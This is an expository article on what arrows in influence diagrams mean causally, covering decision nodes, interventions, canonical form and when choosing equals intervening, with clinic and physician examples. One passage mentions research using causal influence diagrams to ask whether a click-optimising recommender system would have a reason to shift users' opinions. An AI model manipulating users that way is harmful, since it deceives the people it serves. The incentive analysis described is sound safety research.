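# The causal meaning of influence diagrams when the policy is learned or the diagram models an agent

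## What is an influence diagram?

An influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the choices a person can make, the events they are unsure about and the outcomes they care about. Arrows join the nodes, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so the diagram is a directed acyclic graph. The diagram comes with probabilities for the uncertain events and a utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is) for each way things can turn out. A person or program can use these numbers to work out which choice has the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

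Decision analysts invented the influence diagram in the mid-1970s. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* recounts that it replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. A decision tree has a separate branch for every sequence of choices and events, so ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 end points. An influence diagram of the same problem needs one node per variable. In *Influence Diagrams*, the reprint of a paper from the early 1980s, Howard and Matheson (2005) complained that formal descriptions are a poor way to communicate with people who have no mathematical training. They wanted one representation that a computer could evaluate and a client could read.

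Whether the arrows leaving a decision node in an influence diagram represent the effects of acting depends on how the diagram was made and whose decision it describes. Readers tend to assume that they do.

### Nodes and arcs

A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, stands for a variable that the decision maker controls completely. A chance node, drawn as an oval, stands for something uncertain, such as a price or a test result. A utility node, often drawn as a diamond, stands for the criterion for choosing. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and a utility node's value is a fixed function of its parents.

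Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a woman who must put down a deposit on a holiday activity before she knows what the weather will be. The diagram has two chance nodes (Weather and Forecast), one decision node (Activity) and one utility node (Satisfaction). Arrows run from Weather to Forecast, from Forecast to Activity, and from both Weather and Activity to Satisfaction.

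The arrow from Forecast to Activity is an information arc, which means she sees the forecast before she chooses. She remains free to ignore it, and Shachter warns against treating the arrows that enter a decision as a list of what the decision "depends upon". Weather is upstream of Activity, but no arrow joins them directly, so she does not know the weather when she pays the deposit. Adding that arrow would mean that a clairvoyant tells her the weather in advance. Comparing the value of the two diagrams gives the most that any information about the weather could be worth to her.

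The arrow from Weather to Forecast is a relevance arc, the name for any arrow into a chance node. It shows that the analyst states the probability of each forecast conditionally on the weather: so likely a forecast of rain if rain is coming, so likely if it is not. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, set out how to place these arrows. The analyst lists the chance variables in some order, x₁ to xₙ. For each variable xᵢ the decision maker then picks out, from the decisions D and the variables earlier in the list, a set Pa(xᵢ) that makes all the rest irrelevant to it:

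P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, D) = P(xᵢ | Pa(xᵢ))

Every member of that set gets an arrow into xᵢ. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it means that one variable is independent of another given the parents, while an arrow means only that there may be a dependence.

This procedure does not refer to causes, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) points out that influence diagrams do not in general have a causal meaning. If modellers also assume that the arrows into chance and utility nodes show direct causes, they call the diagram a causal influence diagram.

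### Decision rules and policies

Multiplying the conditional probabilities together gives the joint distribution of all the chance variables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | D) = P(x₁ | Pa(x₁)) × … × P(xₙ | Pa(xₙ))

The product contains one factor for each chance node and none for the decision. D appears only to the right of the conditioning bar, so the diagram gives a distribution over events for each available action but no probability that the decision maker will take that action. Analysts deliberately omit this probability because, as Shachter explains, the search for the highest expected value will determine it.

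A decision rule maps what the decision maker observes at a decision to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. If the forecast can be good or bad and the choice is between hiking and a museum, there are four rules without randomness: always hike, always visit the museum, follow the forecast, or do the opposite of what it suggests. A policy consists of one decision rule for each of an agent's decisions, so with a single decision the policy is the same as the decision rule. *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012) describes solving a diagram as finding the policy that maximises expected utility. When there are several decisions, analysts usually assume "no forgetting", which means that at each decision the agent knows everything it knew at earlier ones, including what it chose.

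Once someone supplies a policy π, the decision has its own factor, π(D | Pa(D)), and can be treated in calculations like any chance variable. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, accordingly describe decision variables as having no distribution until the agent chooses one. Until then, the diagram doesn't determine the probability that she goes hiking.

### Conditioning and intervening

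Conditioning on a variable means updating a probability after learning the variable's value. The probability of Y given that D equals d is written P(Y | D=d). Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y | do(D=d)) for the probability of Y when D is set to d in this way.

Shachter's example of a fuel gauge shows why the two need separate symbols. A vehicle needs a full tank to complete its mission, and the gauge indicates whether the tank is full. Suppose the tank is full with probability 0.5, the gauge is right 95 per cent of the time, and the mission succeeds exactly when the tank is full. A driver who reads "full" should expect success with probability P(success | gauge=full) = 0.95. A driver who opens the gauge and pushes the needle to "full" should still expect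 success with probability P(success | do(gauge=full)) = 0.5, since moving the needle puts no fuel in the tank.

The standard way to define interventions exactly is with a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms represent whatever the modeller has left out. They contain all the randomness, so once their values are given, the equations determine every other variable. The intervention do(X=x) replaces the equation for X with the constant X=x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Everitt and colleagues also describe a "soft" intervention, which replaces the equation for X with a different function, so X may still depend on its direct causes but in a new way.

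A structural causal model has an equation for every variable, including actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a physician who prescribes one drug to patients above a certain age and another to the rest. In the model, the equation for treatment describes the physician's habit and the equation for recovery describes the patients' biology. Both are part of the environment for a computer program that watches the clinic. An influence diagram of the physician's problem would leave the treatment equation unspecified. Everitt and colleagues build their formal models this way, with a function for every variable except the decision. Choosing a policy supplies the missing function and produces an ordinary structural causal model, in which do(·) has its usual definition for every variable.

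### The clinic

A small invented example brings these pieces together. A patient arrives at a clinic with an illness that is either mild or severe. Severity, S, is severe with probability 0.5. The clinic decides whether to treat (D=1) or not (D=0), and the patient then recovers (R=1) or does not (R=0). The probability of recovery depends on both severity and treatment:

| Severity | Untreated (D=0) | Treated (D=1) |
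|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Severe | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the diagram, S and R are ovals, D is a rectangle, and the utility is a diamond. The utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Arrows run from S to R, from D to R, and from R to the utility. No information arc enters D, because the decision-maker does not yet know how severe the illness is.

The structural equations need two independent noise terms, N₁ and N₂, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The illness is severe if N₁ is below 0.5. The patient recovers if N₂ is below the figure in the table for their severity and treatment. D has no equation. Setting D from outside leaves the distribution of S as it was, so the effect of treatment is an average over mild and severe patients in equal shares:

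P(R=1 | do(D=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(R=1 | do(D=0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

Treating raises the chance of recovery by 15 percentage points, and a clinic that cares only about recovery should treat.

Suppose a quick test reveals severity before the decision. The diagram gains an information arc from S to D, and a decision rule must specify an action for each test result. Treating everyone still gives a recovery rate of 0.70, against 0.65 for treating only severe cases, 0.60 for treating only mild ones and 0.55 for treating nobody. The test has no value here because treatment is the better option whatever the result. But suppose treatment itself lowers utility by 0.15, which adds an arrow from D to the diamond. Treating everyone and treating nobody then both give an expected utility of 0.55, while treating only severe cases gives 0.575. The clinic should now be willing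 to give up as much as 0.025 of utility for the test.

To read P(R=1 | D=1) as the probability that R=1 after learning that a patient was treated, we need a policy, because the clinic's diagram assigns no probability to D. If the clinic decides treatment by coin toss, learning that a patient was treated reveals nothing about severity, and the conditional probability is 0.70, the same as the interventional one. If severity influenced who was treated, as it did in the clinic's past records, the two can differ.

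The equations also determine what would have happened to a particular patient under the other action, which the probabilities do not. A patient with a mild illness and an N₂ of 0.85 recovers if treated, because 0.85 is below 0.9, but not if untreated, because 0.85 is above 0.8. Hammond and colleagues, following Pearl, put such counterfactual questions on a level above questions about interventions, because answering them takes stronger assumptions. In the clinic example, the extra assumption is that the two actions share one noise term, which means that treatment never harms anyone who would have recovered without it. A modeller could instead give each patient two independent noise terms, one that decides recovery if treated and one that decides it if untreated. Every figure in the table would stay the same, as would 0.70 and 0.55, so no amount of data on recovery rates could distinguish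 the two models. But in the second model, 8 per cent of mild patients (0.8 × 0.1) would recover if left alone and fail to recover if treated.

### Three uses of the same diagram

Howard and Matheson intended influence diagrams to help people make decisions. The person facing the decision draws the diagram, or has an analyst draw it. The diagram has a blank at the decision node, and that person uses the rest of the diagram to work out how best to fill it.

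An outsider may also draw the diagram to understand someone else. Shachter describes how two people would model a screening test for a disease. Treatment is the patient's decision, so the patient draws it as a rectangle. The health care provider who offers the test doesn't control that decision and is therefore uncertain about it, so the provider draws it as an oval. Everitt and colleagues also model from the outside, but they keep the rectangle. They use influence diagrams to predict how machine learning systems will behave after training to optimise an objective. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user. The posts affect the user's opinions and clicks, the opinions also affect the clicks, and the objective rewards clicks. The designers want to know whether such a system would have a reason to shift the user's opinions to get more clicks.

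*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a report of measurements. Sunshine influences the measurements, but the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility node, because the developers who score the answers cannot see whether the sun shone. In such work the policy comes from a training process, or in other cases from a habit or another person's deliberation. An outside modeller does not choose the policy and has to find out or assume what it will be.

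The diagram can also be a model held by the agent it describes. Friedl and colleagues represent their AI system's beliefs as a causal model of the world, and a complete enough model will include the agent and its decision. The agent might then assign a probability to its decision, the one variable that has no probability in a decision maker's diagram. For example, a doctor who knows that she has treated nine out of ten such patients might give D=1 a probability of 0.9 before deciding about the next one, and so predict a choice that is still hers to make.

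The clinic's diagram could serve all three roles with its nodes, arrows and table unchanged. A doctor could use it to choose a treatment, a hospital inspector could use it to predict the doctor's choice, and the doctor could use it to reason about a world that includes her. Does the arrow from treatment to recovery mean the same thing in each case?

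## Do the arrows leaving a decision node state causes?

When Howard and Matheson introduced influence diagrams, an arrow from treatment to recovery represented a claim about probabilities. Relevance arcs between chance nodes did too, so analysts can often reverse them. In the holiday example, suppose an analyst knows how common each kind of weather is and how likely each forecast is in that weather. She can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each kind of weather is after each forecast, then redraw the arrow to run from Forecast to Weather. Both diagrams represent the same beliefs, although forecasts do not cause weather.

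Howard and Matheson introduced the name "influence diagram", but Howard later preferred the word "relevance". The *Handbook of Decision Analysis* explains that he did so because an arrow between two uncertain events means that knowledge of one is relevant to knowledge of the other, which is different from one event influencing the other. By 2004 he was using "relevance diagram" for a diagram with only chance nodes and "decision diagram" for one that also has decisions and values. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* cites a 1990 chapter by Howard titled "From influence to relevance to knowledge".

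Statisticians could develop the theory of influence diagrams without mentioning causes. Smith (1989), in *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, made Howard and Matheson's results rigorous by treating the graph as a set of conditional independence statements. But people who use influence diagrams want to know what will happen if they act, which sounds like a causal question. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, the online version of a 1994 conference paper, remark that decision analysts had worried about the effects of decisions for over a decade while avoiding causal language. They thought this was mainly because nobody had defined cause precisely. They built a definition from ideas that decision analysts already accepted, and then compared the arrows with it.

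### Acts, states and consequences

Heckerman and Shachter start from the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, who described a choice in terms of acts (the available actions), states of the world and consequences. In Savage's example, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be bad. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The state of the world is whether the sixth egg is good. If he breaks a bad egg into the bowl, he has no omelette and has wasted five good eggs. The act and the state together determine the consequence, so all his uncertainty about the consequence comes from uncertainty about the state.

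The man can find out whether the egg was bad, but in most decisions the state is harder to observe. If a smoker is deciding whether to quit, and the model's only outcome is whether she gets lung cancer, there are four possible states: she gets cancer only if she continues, only if she quits, in both cases or in neither. She will never know for certain which state she was in, because she cannot both continue and quit. In general, a decision with *a* acts and *c* consequences has at most *cᵃ* states worth distinguishing.

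### Unresponsive variables

Write X[s, d] for the value that a variable X takes in state s under act d. X is unresponsive to the decision D if

X[s, d₁] = X[s, d₂]

for every possible state s and every pair of acts d₁ and d₂. The condition of the sixth egg is unresponsive to what the man does with it, while the number of eggs in the finished omelette is responsive. A decision maker cannot observe a responsive variable before she chooses, because its value partly depends on her choice.

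A state counts as possible if the decision maker gives it some probability, so the definition concerns her beliefs. Someone who thinks smoking causes cancer and someone who thinks a gene causes both can each apply the definition correctly and get different answers.

Heckerman and Shachter also need a restricted version. X is unresponsive to D in states limited by Y if, for every possible state s and every pair of acts d₁ and d₂,

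Y[s, d₁] = Y[s, d₂] ⟹ X[s, d₁] = X[s, d₂]

In words, whenever switching from one act to another leaves Y the same, it leaves X the same too.

Their main example is a physician who recommends for or against a treatment. The patient may or may not take it and may or may not recover, which gives four possible consequences. With two acts, there are 4² = 16 states. The physician rules out the four in which the patient would do the same thing whatever she recommended but would recover after only one of the two recommendations. In the remaining 12 states, her recommendation can change whether the patient recovers only by changing whether he takes the treatment. Recovery is therefore unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by treatment taken.

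### Causes relative to a decision

A set of variables C is a set of causes for X with respect to D if X is unresponsive to D in states limited by C, and no proper subset of C meets this condition. In the physician's problem, recovery is responsive to the recommendation, so the empty set does not meet the condition. Treatment taken meets it alone, so it is a cause of recovery. The recommendation also meets it alone, since holding the recommendation fixed trivially holds recovery fixed in each state. A variable can thus have more than one set of causes. The two variables together are not a set of causes, because each is sufficient without the other.

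Defining causes "with respect to D" has a consequence that readers may find odd. Suppose a gene affects how patients react to both advice and treatment. The recommendation cannot change anyone's genes, and Heckerman and Shachter prove that a variable unresponsive to D is never a cause of anything with respect to D. So the gene does not cause recovery with respect to the recommendation. A modeller who wants to say that it does must name a decision, real or imaginary, that would alter the gene, such as retroviral therapy.

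They regard this as an advantage because it makes people say which change they have in mind. One of their examples is whether a person's sex causes breast cancer. Someone could believe that changing the chromosomes at conception would alter the risk but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. Sex would then be a cause with respect to the first decision but not the second, so the sentence "sex causes breast cancer" would be ambiguous. Another example is a cylinder of gas with a movable top. An experimenter who puts weights on the top sets the pressure, which determines the volume. If she instead fixes the top at a chosen height, she sets the volume, which determines the pressure. The cause therefore depends on the decision, and she cannot have both decisions available at once.

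### An effect without an arrow, and an arrow without a direct effect

An arrow leaving a decision node does show an effect when the decision is the other node's only parent and the arrow marks a real difference in probability. Heckerman and Shachter prove that a variable unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of it, so if the chance of recovery differs between treatments, recovery must be responsive to treatment. The proof assumes that the choice is no evidence about the state of the world. That assumption is natural for someone who is deliberating, but an outsider who watches the decision-maker's habits may have reason to doubt it.

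A missing arrow does not show that the decision has no effect. Suppose a gambler bets heads or tails on a fair coin, and the person tossing it does not know the bet. Whichever way the coin lands, the gambler wins with one bet and loses with the other. Winning is responsive to the bet, so the bet is a cause of winning. But the chance of winning is ½ with either bet. If the diagram contains only Bet and Win, the two are independent and the analyst has no reason to draw an arrow.

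The analyst can leave out the arrow only if the coin is exactly fair. If it lands heads with probability 0.51, betting heads wins 51 per cent of the time and betting tails 49 per cent, so she must add the arrow. She must also add it if she includes the coin as its own node, because given the coin's outcome, the bet determines who wins.

The physician's problem has the opposite fault, and some invented numbers show how it arises. Suppose half the patients carry the gene. Carriers take the treatment whatever the physician says, and they never recover. The others do as she recommends, and recover only if they take the treatment. If she recommends it, everyone takes it and half recover. If she recommends against it, only the carriers take it and nobody recovers:

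| Recommendation | Share who take the treatment | Recovery among those who take it | Recovery overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Against | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Among patients who take the treatment, recovery is statistically dependent on the physician's recommendation, because a patient who takes the treatment against the physician's advice must carry the gene, while one who takes it on her advice may not. An analyst who leaves the gene out of the diagram therefore needs an arrow from Recommendation to Recovery as well as one from Treatment to Recovery. A reader who mistook the extra arrow for a direct effect would conclude that the physician's advice helps patients in some way other than by getting them to take the treatment.

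Heckerman and Shachter claimed in their 1994 paper that if X is unresponsive to D in states limited by Y, then X and D are independent given Y. In their 1995 article, they use the physician's problem to show that this independence does not follow.

### Why the diagram still works for choosing

Neither fault leads to the wrong choice of action. To find an action's expected utility, the decision maker needs only the probability of each consequence given that action, which the diagram provides. The gambler's diagram correctly gives the two bets the same value. The physician's diagram correctly gives recovery rates of 50 per cent and zero, so she should recommend the treatment.

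In the physician's case, the extra arrow is necessary to get these numbers right. Without it, the diagram could hold only one recovery rate for patients who take the treatment, but that rate would have to be 50 per cent to fit the top row of the table and zero to fit the bottom row. An analyst who deleted the arrow because it is "not causal" would therefore make the diagram inaccurate, unless they also added the gene.

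An ordinary influence diagram can give wrong answers to counterfactual questions. A gambler who bet heads and lost knows that tails would have won. The diagram with only Bet and Win gives a probability of ½ that tails would have won, because it does not represent that the coin would have landed the same way whichever bet he made. More generally, an ordinary influence diagram does not guarantee that its chance nodes without parents would keep their values under a different action, or that each responsive variable would depend on its parents in the same way.

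### Canonical form

Heckerman and Shachter get these guarantees by moving all the uncertainty into variables that the decision cannot change. They do it with mapping variables. The mapping variable X(Y) has one value for each way in which X could depend on Y. For the physician's patient, there are four ways in which taking the treatment could depend on her recommendation:

| Kind of patient | If she recommends the treatment | If she recommends against it |
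|---|---|---|
| Complier | takes it | does not take it |
| Defier | does not take it | takes it |
| Always-taker | takes it | takes it |
| Never-taker | does not take it | does not take it |

The physician does not know which kind of patient she has, but her recommendation does not change his kind. Anyone who knew both his kind and her recommendation would know whether he takes the treatment.

An influence diagram is in canonical form if every chance node that is responsive to the decisions is downstream of a decision node, and every chance node downstream of a decision node is a deterministic function of its parents. Any chance node with no directed path to it from a decision is therefore unresponsive. The ordinary diagram lacked this causal information.

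To put a diagram in canonical form, the analyst first lists the unresponsive variables. For each responsive variable, she then finds a set of causes, adds the mapping variable from those causes to the variable, and makes the variable a function of the causes and the mapping variable. Finally, she works out which unresponsive variables, including the new mapping variables, depend on one another. In the gambler's problem, only two values of the mapping variable from Bet to Win have nonzero probability, "wins only with heads" and "wins only with tails", so this variable amounts to the coin itself. Win is now a function of the bet and the mapping variable, so the diagram gains the missing arrow from Bet to Win.

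The physician's problem needs another mapping variable, from treatment taken to recovery. It has four possible values: the treatment helps, the treatment hurts, the patient recovers regardless, or he never recovers. An always-taker takes the treatment whatever the physician recommends, so if he recovers, no available action would reveal whether the treatment helped him or he would have recovered anyway. Savage's framework allows only variables that the act and the state determine, and they do not determine this one. Heckerman and Shachter therefore add a decision that directly sets whether the patient takes the treatment. In the resulting diagram, the gene has arrows to both mapping variables, and the arrow from Recommendation to Recovery disappears.

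Suppose the physician recommended the treatment to a patient, who took it and recovered. She can now ask whether he would have recovered if she had advised against it. To answer this, she copies the recommendation and every variable that responds to it. She does not copy the gene or the mapping variables, because the recommendation cannot affect them. She then enters what happened into the original variables and the opposite recommendation into the copy, and computes the probability that he recovers in the copy.

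The calculation is easy to do by hand from the list of states. Three of the 12 fit what she saw: a complier whom the treatment helped, a complier who would have recovered anyway, and an always-taker who recovers. If she had given these states probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the answer would be 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, because the patient would still have recovered in the last two.

Canonical form requires the decision maker to specify more probabilities. She needs two to describe how often patients take the treatment after each recommendation, but three to describe the four kinds of patient. As with the clinic's two noise models, data on what happens after each action may not determine the extra number. If X has *c* possible values and Y has *a*, the mapping variable from Y to X has as many as *cᵃ* values, although reasonable independence assumptions can reduce the work.

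Canonical form can be useful in practice even without an interest in counterfactuals, because it generalises a form that Howard developed for calculating the value of information. The smoker cannot buy advance knowledge of whether she will get cancer, because that depends on what she decides, but she might be able to take a test that measures how susceptible her lungs are to tobacco smoke. The result would be evidence about the mapping variable from smoking to cancer, and the value of knowing that variable exactly is an upper limit on what she should pay for the test. For the gambler, if a win pays £1 and a loss pays nothing, knowing the mapping variable in advance raises his expected payoff from 50p to £1, so he should pay at most 50p for it.

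### Is an intervention a basic idea?

Judea Pearl assumes that each variable has an "atomic intervention", which can either leave the variable alone or force it to take a chosen value, and which affects other variables only through that variable. He takes this idea as basic and uses it to say what his causal graphs mean. Heckerman and Shachter object that a person needs causal knowledge to recognise an atomic intervention.

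Their example has two variables: whether a man considers himself wealthy and whether he considers himself happy. Suppose someone gives him a large sum of money and tells him it is stolen. If he does not care where his money comes from, the gift is an atomic intervention on wealth. If he is more typical, knowing that the money is stolen also affects his happiness directly, and the gift is not atomic. So we have to know whether the gift directly causes happiness before we can classify it as atomic, although the classification was supposed to explain what causes are.

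They define direct intervention instead of taking it as given. A decision is a direct intervention on X if X responds to it and every other variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by X. An atomic intervention on X is a direct intervention with the options "do nothing" and "set X to x" for each value x. If the physician pays her patient to take the treatment, a small payment is plausibly a direct intervention on whether he takes it. A large payment may not be, because he could spend it on better health care, which would affect his recovery by another route. Giving him a drug without his knowledge is a direct intervention if the drug works chemically, but not if it works only as a placebo, because secrecy removes the placebo effect.

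A defender of Pearl can reply that do(·) is an operation on equations, not a particular kind of action such as a gift. It replaces the equation for wealth and leaves the equation for happiness alone. Giving someone stolen money also changes another input to the equation for happiness, so it is a different operation. Working out whether a real action matches do(·) takes causal knowledge, but one also needs some physics to tell whether a thermometer is accurate, and that is no reason to think temperature is ill-defined.

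The defender can also question whether Heckerman and Shachter avoid circularity. Their test is whether the man's happiness would be the same under any two actions that left his wealth the same. Anyone who can answer that already knows whether the gift affects happiness directly. They acknowledge that their approach depends on people finding such restricted counterfactual questions easy to answer, and their evidence is their own experience with decision makers. They also rely on hypothetical decisions. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, a 1995 conference paper (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), says that the decisions that set variables directly need not be possible in practice. Such decisions are close to the idealised interventions that Pearl assumes.

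The objection seems right as a warning that modellers cannot tell whether an action is atomic by looking at the action alone. It is less convincing as a criticism of Pearl's foundations, since both sides start from something counterfactual. It also makes little difference to the calculations. Heckerman and Shachter prove that canonical form yields Pearl's structural equations if every variable has one atomic intervention and its causes are that intervention and its parents in the graph. The mapping variables replace his noise terms.

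Any diagram in canonical form can be written as a structural-equation model, though sometimes only by adding hidden common causes. Canonical form can require fewer probabilities. By their count, the physician's problem with the gene takes 13 in canonical form and 31 in Pearl's.

### What a causal influence diagram assumes

Everitt and colleagues (2019, 2021) assume Pearl's framework and add decisions and utilities to it. They also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another. Calling the diagram causal therefore adds several assumptions to those of an ordinary influence diagram.

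In a causal influence diagram, the arrow between Weather and Forecast must point from Weather to Forecast, because intervening on the weather would change the forecast but intervening on the forecast would not change the weather. Canonical form allows either direction, since neither variable responds to the choice of holiday activity. Heckerman and Shachter see no need to explain causally the dependencies that the decision maker cannot affect, whereas a causal influence diagram requires a causal explanation for every arrow into a chance or utility node.

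Assuming that the noise terms are independent requires the diagram to include any cause that two of its variables share, because omitting it would make their noise terms correlated. The physician's diagram must therefore include the gene. It then has no arrow from Recommendation to Recovery, because the function for recovery depends only on the gene and whether the patient took the treatment. The gambler's diagram must include an arrow from Bet to Win even if the coin is left to the noise term, because the function for winning compares the bet with the coin.

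So a causal influence diagram avoids both faults that Heckerman and Shachter found, because the modeller has promised to draw the arrows in the right direction and to leave out no common causes. She cannot check from the probabilities used for choosing whether she has done so. A modeller who did not know about the gene might look only at patients whom the physician had advised against treatment. None of them recovered, whether or not they took the treatment, so she would conclude that it does nothing, although giving it to all patients would cure half of them.

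The name "causal influence diagram" can mislead, because Heckerman and Shachter had already used it in 1994 for something weaker. They required only that each variable be unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by its parents. Under this rule, the analyst must draw the arrow from Bet to Win, but the rule does not remove the extra arrow from Recommendation to Recovery or fix the direction of arrows between variables that no decision affects.

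### What each arrow commits the modeller to

An arrow into a decision node is an information arc under all these conventions. If a variable has no arrow into the decision, the agent does not observe it before deciding, unless "no forgetting" implies that the agent already knows it. In a causal influence diagram, specifying a policy makes the decision a function of what the agent observes, so these arrows can then represent causal effects as well.

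For an arrow from X into a chance node Y, the commitments differ. X may be a decision or another chance variable.

| Convention | Arrow from X to Y | No arrow from X to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence diagram | The modeller gives the probability of Y conditionally on X. X need not be a direct cause of Y. | If X is a decision or comes before Y in the modeller's ordering, Y is independent of X given Y's parents. X may still be a cause of Y. |
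| Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 rule | The same as in an ordinary diagram. | The same independence. Also, in every possible state, switching between actions that leave Y's parents the same leaves Y the same. |
| Canonical form, Y downstream of a decision | X is an input to the function that fixes Y. | X is not an input to that function. Once Y's parents have their values, X makes no further difference to Y. |
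| Canonical form, Y not downstream of a decision | Y may depend on X in probability. X need not be a cause of Y. | If X comes before Y in the ordering, Y is independent of X given Y's parents. With or without this arrow, no available action changes Y in any possible state. |
| Causal influence diagram of Everitt and colleagues | X is a direct cause of Y. An intervention on X may change Y even if Y's other parents keep their values. | X is not a direct cause of Y. An intervention on X cannot change Y if Y's parents keep their values. With or without this arrow, X and Y have no common cause outside the diagram. |

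## When is choosing an action the same as intervening on it?

In a causal influence diagram, the arrow from treatment to recovery describes what would happen if someone set the treatment from outside. But a doctor's choice of treatment has causes, such as her training and what she has just seen in the patient. Under three assumptions, this difference between choosing and intervening does not affect the probabilities she needs. This result also explains why analysts can leave a decision node without a distribution.

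### Why the policy cancels

Write d for the action and pa for the values of the decision's parents, meaning everything the agent observes before acting. Suppose that all the arrows are causal, that the decision depends only on its parents and on noise independent of every other noise term, and that the policy gives every action a positive probability whatever the agent observes. Then, for any chance variable Y,

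P(y | d, pa) = P(y | do(d), pa)

The proof takes a few lines. Once the agent has a policy π, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ, d) = π(d | pa) × P(x₁ | Pa(x₁)) × … × P(xₙ | Pa(xₙ))

Intervening on D removes the factor π and leaves the rest of the product, with D equal to d wherever D is a parent:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(d)) = P(x₁ | Pa(x₁)) × … × P(xₙ | Pa(xₙ))

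To find the probability of y together with pa, add up each product over the values of all the other variables. The policy factor depends only on d and pa, which stay fixed during the adding, so it comes out in front:

P(y, d, pa) = π(d | pa) × P(y, pa | do(d))

Summing over y as well gives P(d, pa) = π(d | pa) × P(pa | do(d)). Dividing one equation by the other cancels π(d | pa) and gives the result.

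The clinic's past records show the cancellation in numbers. The doctors could see how ill each patient was, and they treated 90 per cent of severe cases and 10 per cent of mild ones. For 1,000 typical patients the records would look like this:

| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Mild (500) | 50 | 45 (90%) | 450 | 360 (80%) |
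| All (1,000) | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 375 (75%) |

Among both severe and mild patients, the recovery rates match those in the clinic's original table, which describe what treatment does. If the doctors had treated 20 per cent of severe cases instead of 90, they would have treated 100 severe patients and 50 of them, again half, would have recovered. The policy changes how many patients of each severity are treated, but not how often treated or untreated patients of that severity recover.

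To compare actions, an agent needs only the probabilities of the outcomes under each action, not the probability that she will take it. Dawid (2014) illustrates this in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* with a man who has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. The man needs a distribution for how long the headache will last under each choice, but he doesn't need a probability that he will take the aspirin.

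The equality also covers variables upstream of the decision. For these, it means that once the agent has taken account of what she observed, her choice is no further evidence about them. Most of the philosophical debate has been about this claim.

### What breaks without each assumption

Suppose the clinic's records list only treatment and recovery. Severity now influences both from outside the diagram, so the decision's noise is no longer independent of the noise in recovery. Treating everyone instead of nobody raises the recovery rate from 0.55 to 0.70. But a modeller who reads the bottom row of the table finds P(R=1 | D=1) = 0.54 and P(R=1 | D=0) = 0.75, and concludes that treatment lowers the recovery rate by 21 percentage points. The treated patients did worse because nine in ten of them were severely ill.

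If the doctors had been less selective, treating two-thirds of severe cases and one-third of mild ones, treated and untreated patients would both have recovered at a rate of about 63 per cent, and the treatment would wrongly have looked useless. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern, 2016) describes the same kind of cancellation with an imagined gene that makes people smoke and also protects them from lung cancer. If the gene were just common enough, smokers would have no more lung cancer than non-smokers, even though smoking raised the risk for carriers and non-carriers alike.

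Arrows that point the wrong way can cause similar errors. A modeller could fit the full records equally well with an arrow from treatment to severity, setting the probability of severe illness to 0.9 for treated patients and 0.1 for untreated ones. In that diagram the decision has no parents, so the equality gives P(R=1 | do(D=1)) = P(R=1 | D=1) = 0.54. The calculation is correct for that diagram, but the answer is wrong because treatment does not make anyone severely ill. The arrow between Weather and Forecast in the holiday example could point either way without causing an error, because the proof only needs every factor apart from the policy to stay the same when someone sets the decision.

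If an action has zero probability, the left side of the equality is undefined. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the records would contain no untreated severe cases, and computing P(R=1 | D=0, severe) would mean dividing zero by zero. P(R=1 | do(D=0), severe) would still be 0.3, but the modeller would have to get it from another source. A modeller who already has the clinic's table can avoid the problem by calculating with a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

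The result requires weaker assumptions than a causal influence diagram makes. In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) object to Pearl's assumption that all the noise terms are independent. They argue that it is untestable and lets modellers derive causal quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could establish. Their objection may well be right, but it does not affect the equality, because the equality concerns only probabilities under one action at a time.

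### Dawid's regime indicators

The equality compares a clinic where doctors choose as usual with a clinic where someone else sets the treatment. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, adds this comparison to the diagram with a node F, called a regime indicator. F=1 means everyone gets the treatment, and F=0 means nobody does. F=∅, the "idle" regime, means treatment comes about as it normally does. F has no probability distribution. It labels three separate distributions over the same variables, and an analyst has to argue for any link between them.

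The simplest link would be

R ⟂ F | D

where ⟂ means "is independent of". In words, once we know which treatment a patient received, it makes no difference to the probability of recovery whether someone imposed the treatment or it arose naturally. If this held, the recovery rates in the records would be the rates to expect from acting. In the clinic it fails, since treated patients recover at a rate of 54 per cent in the idle regime and 70 per cent when everyone gets the treatment.

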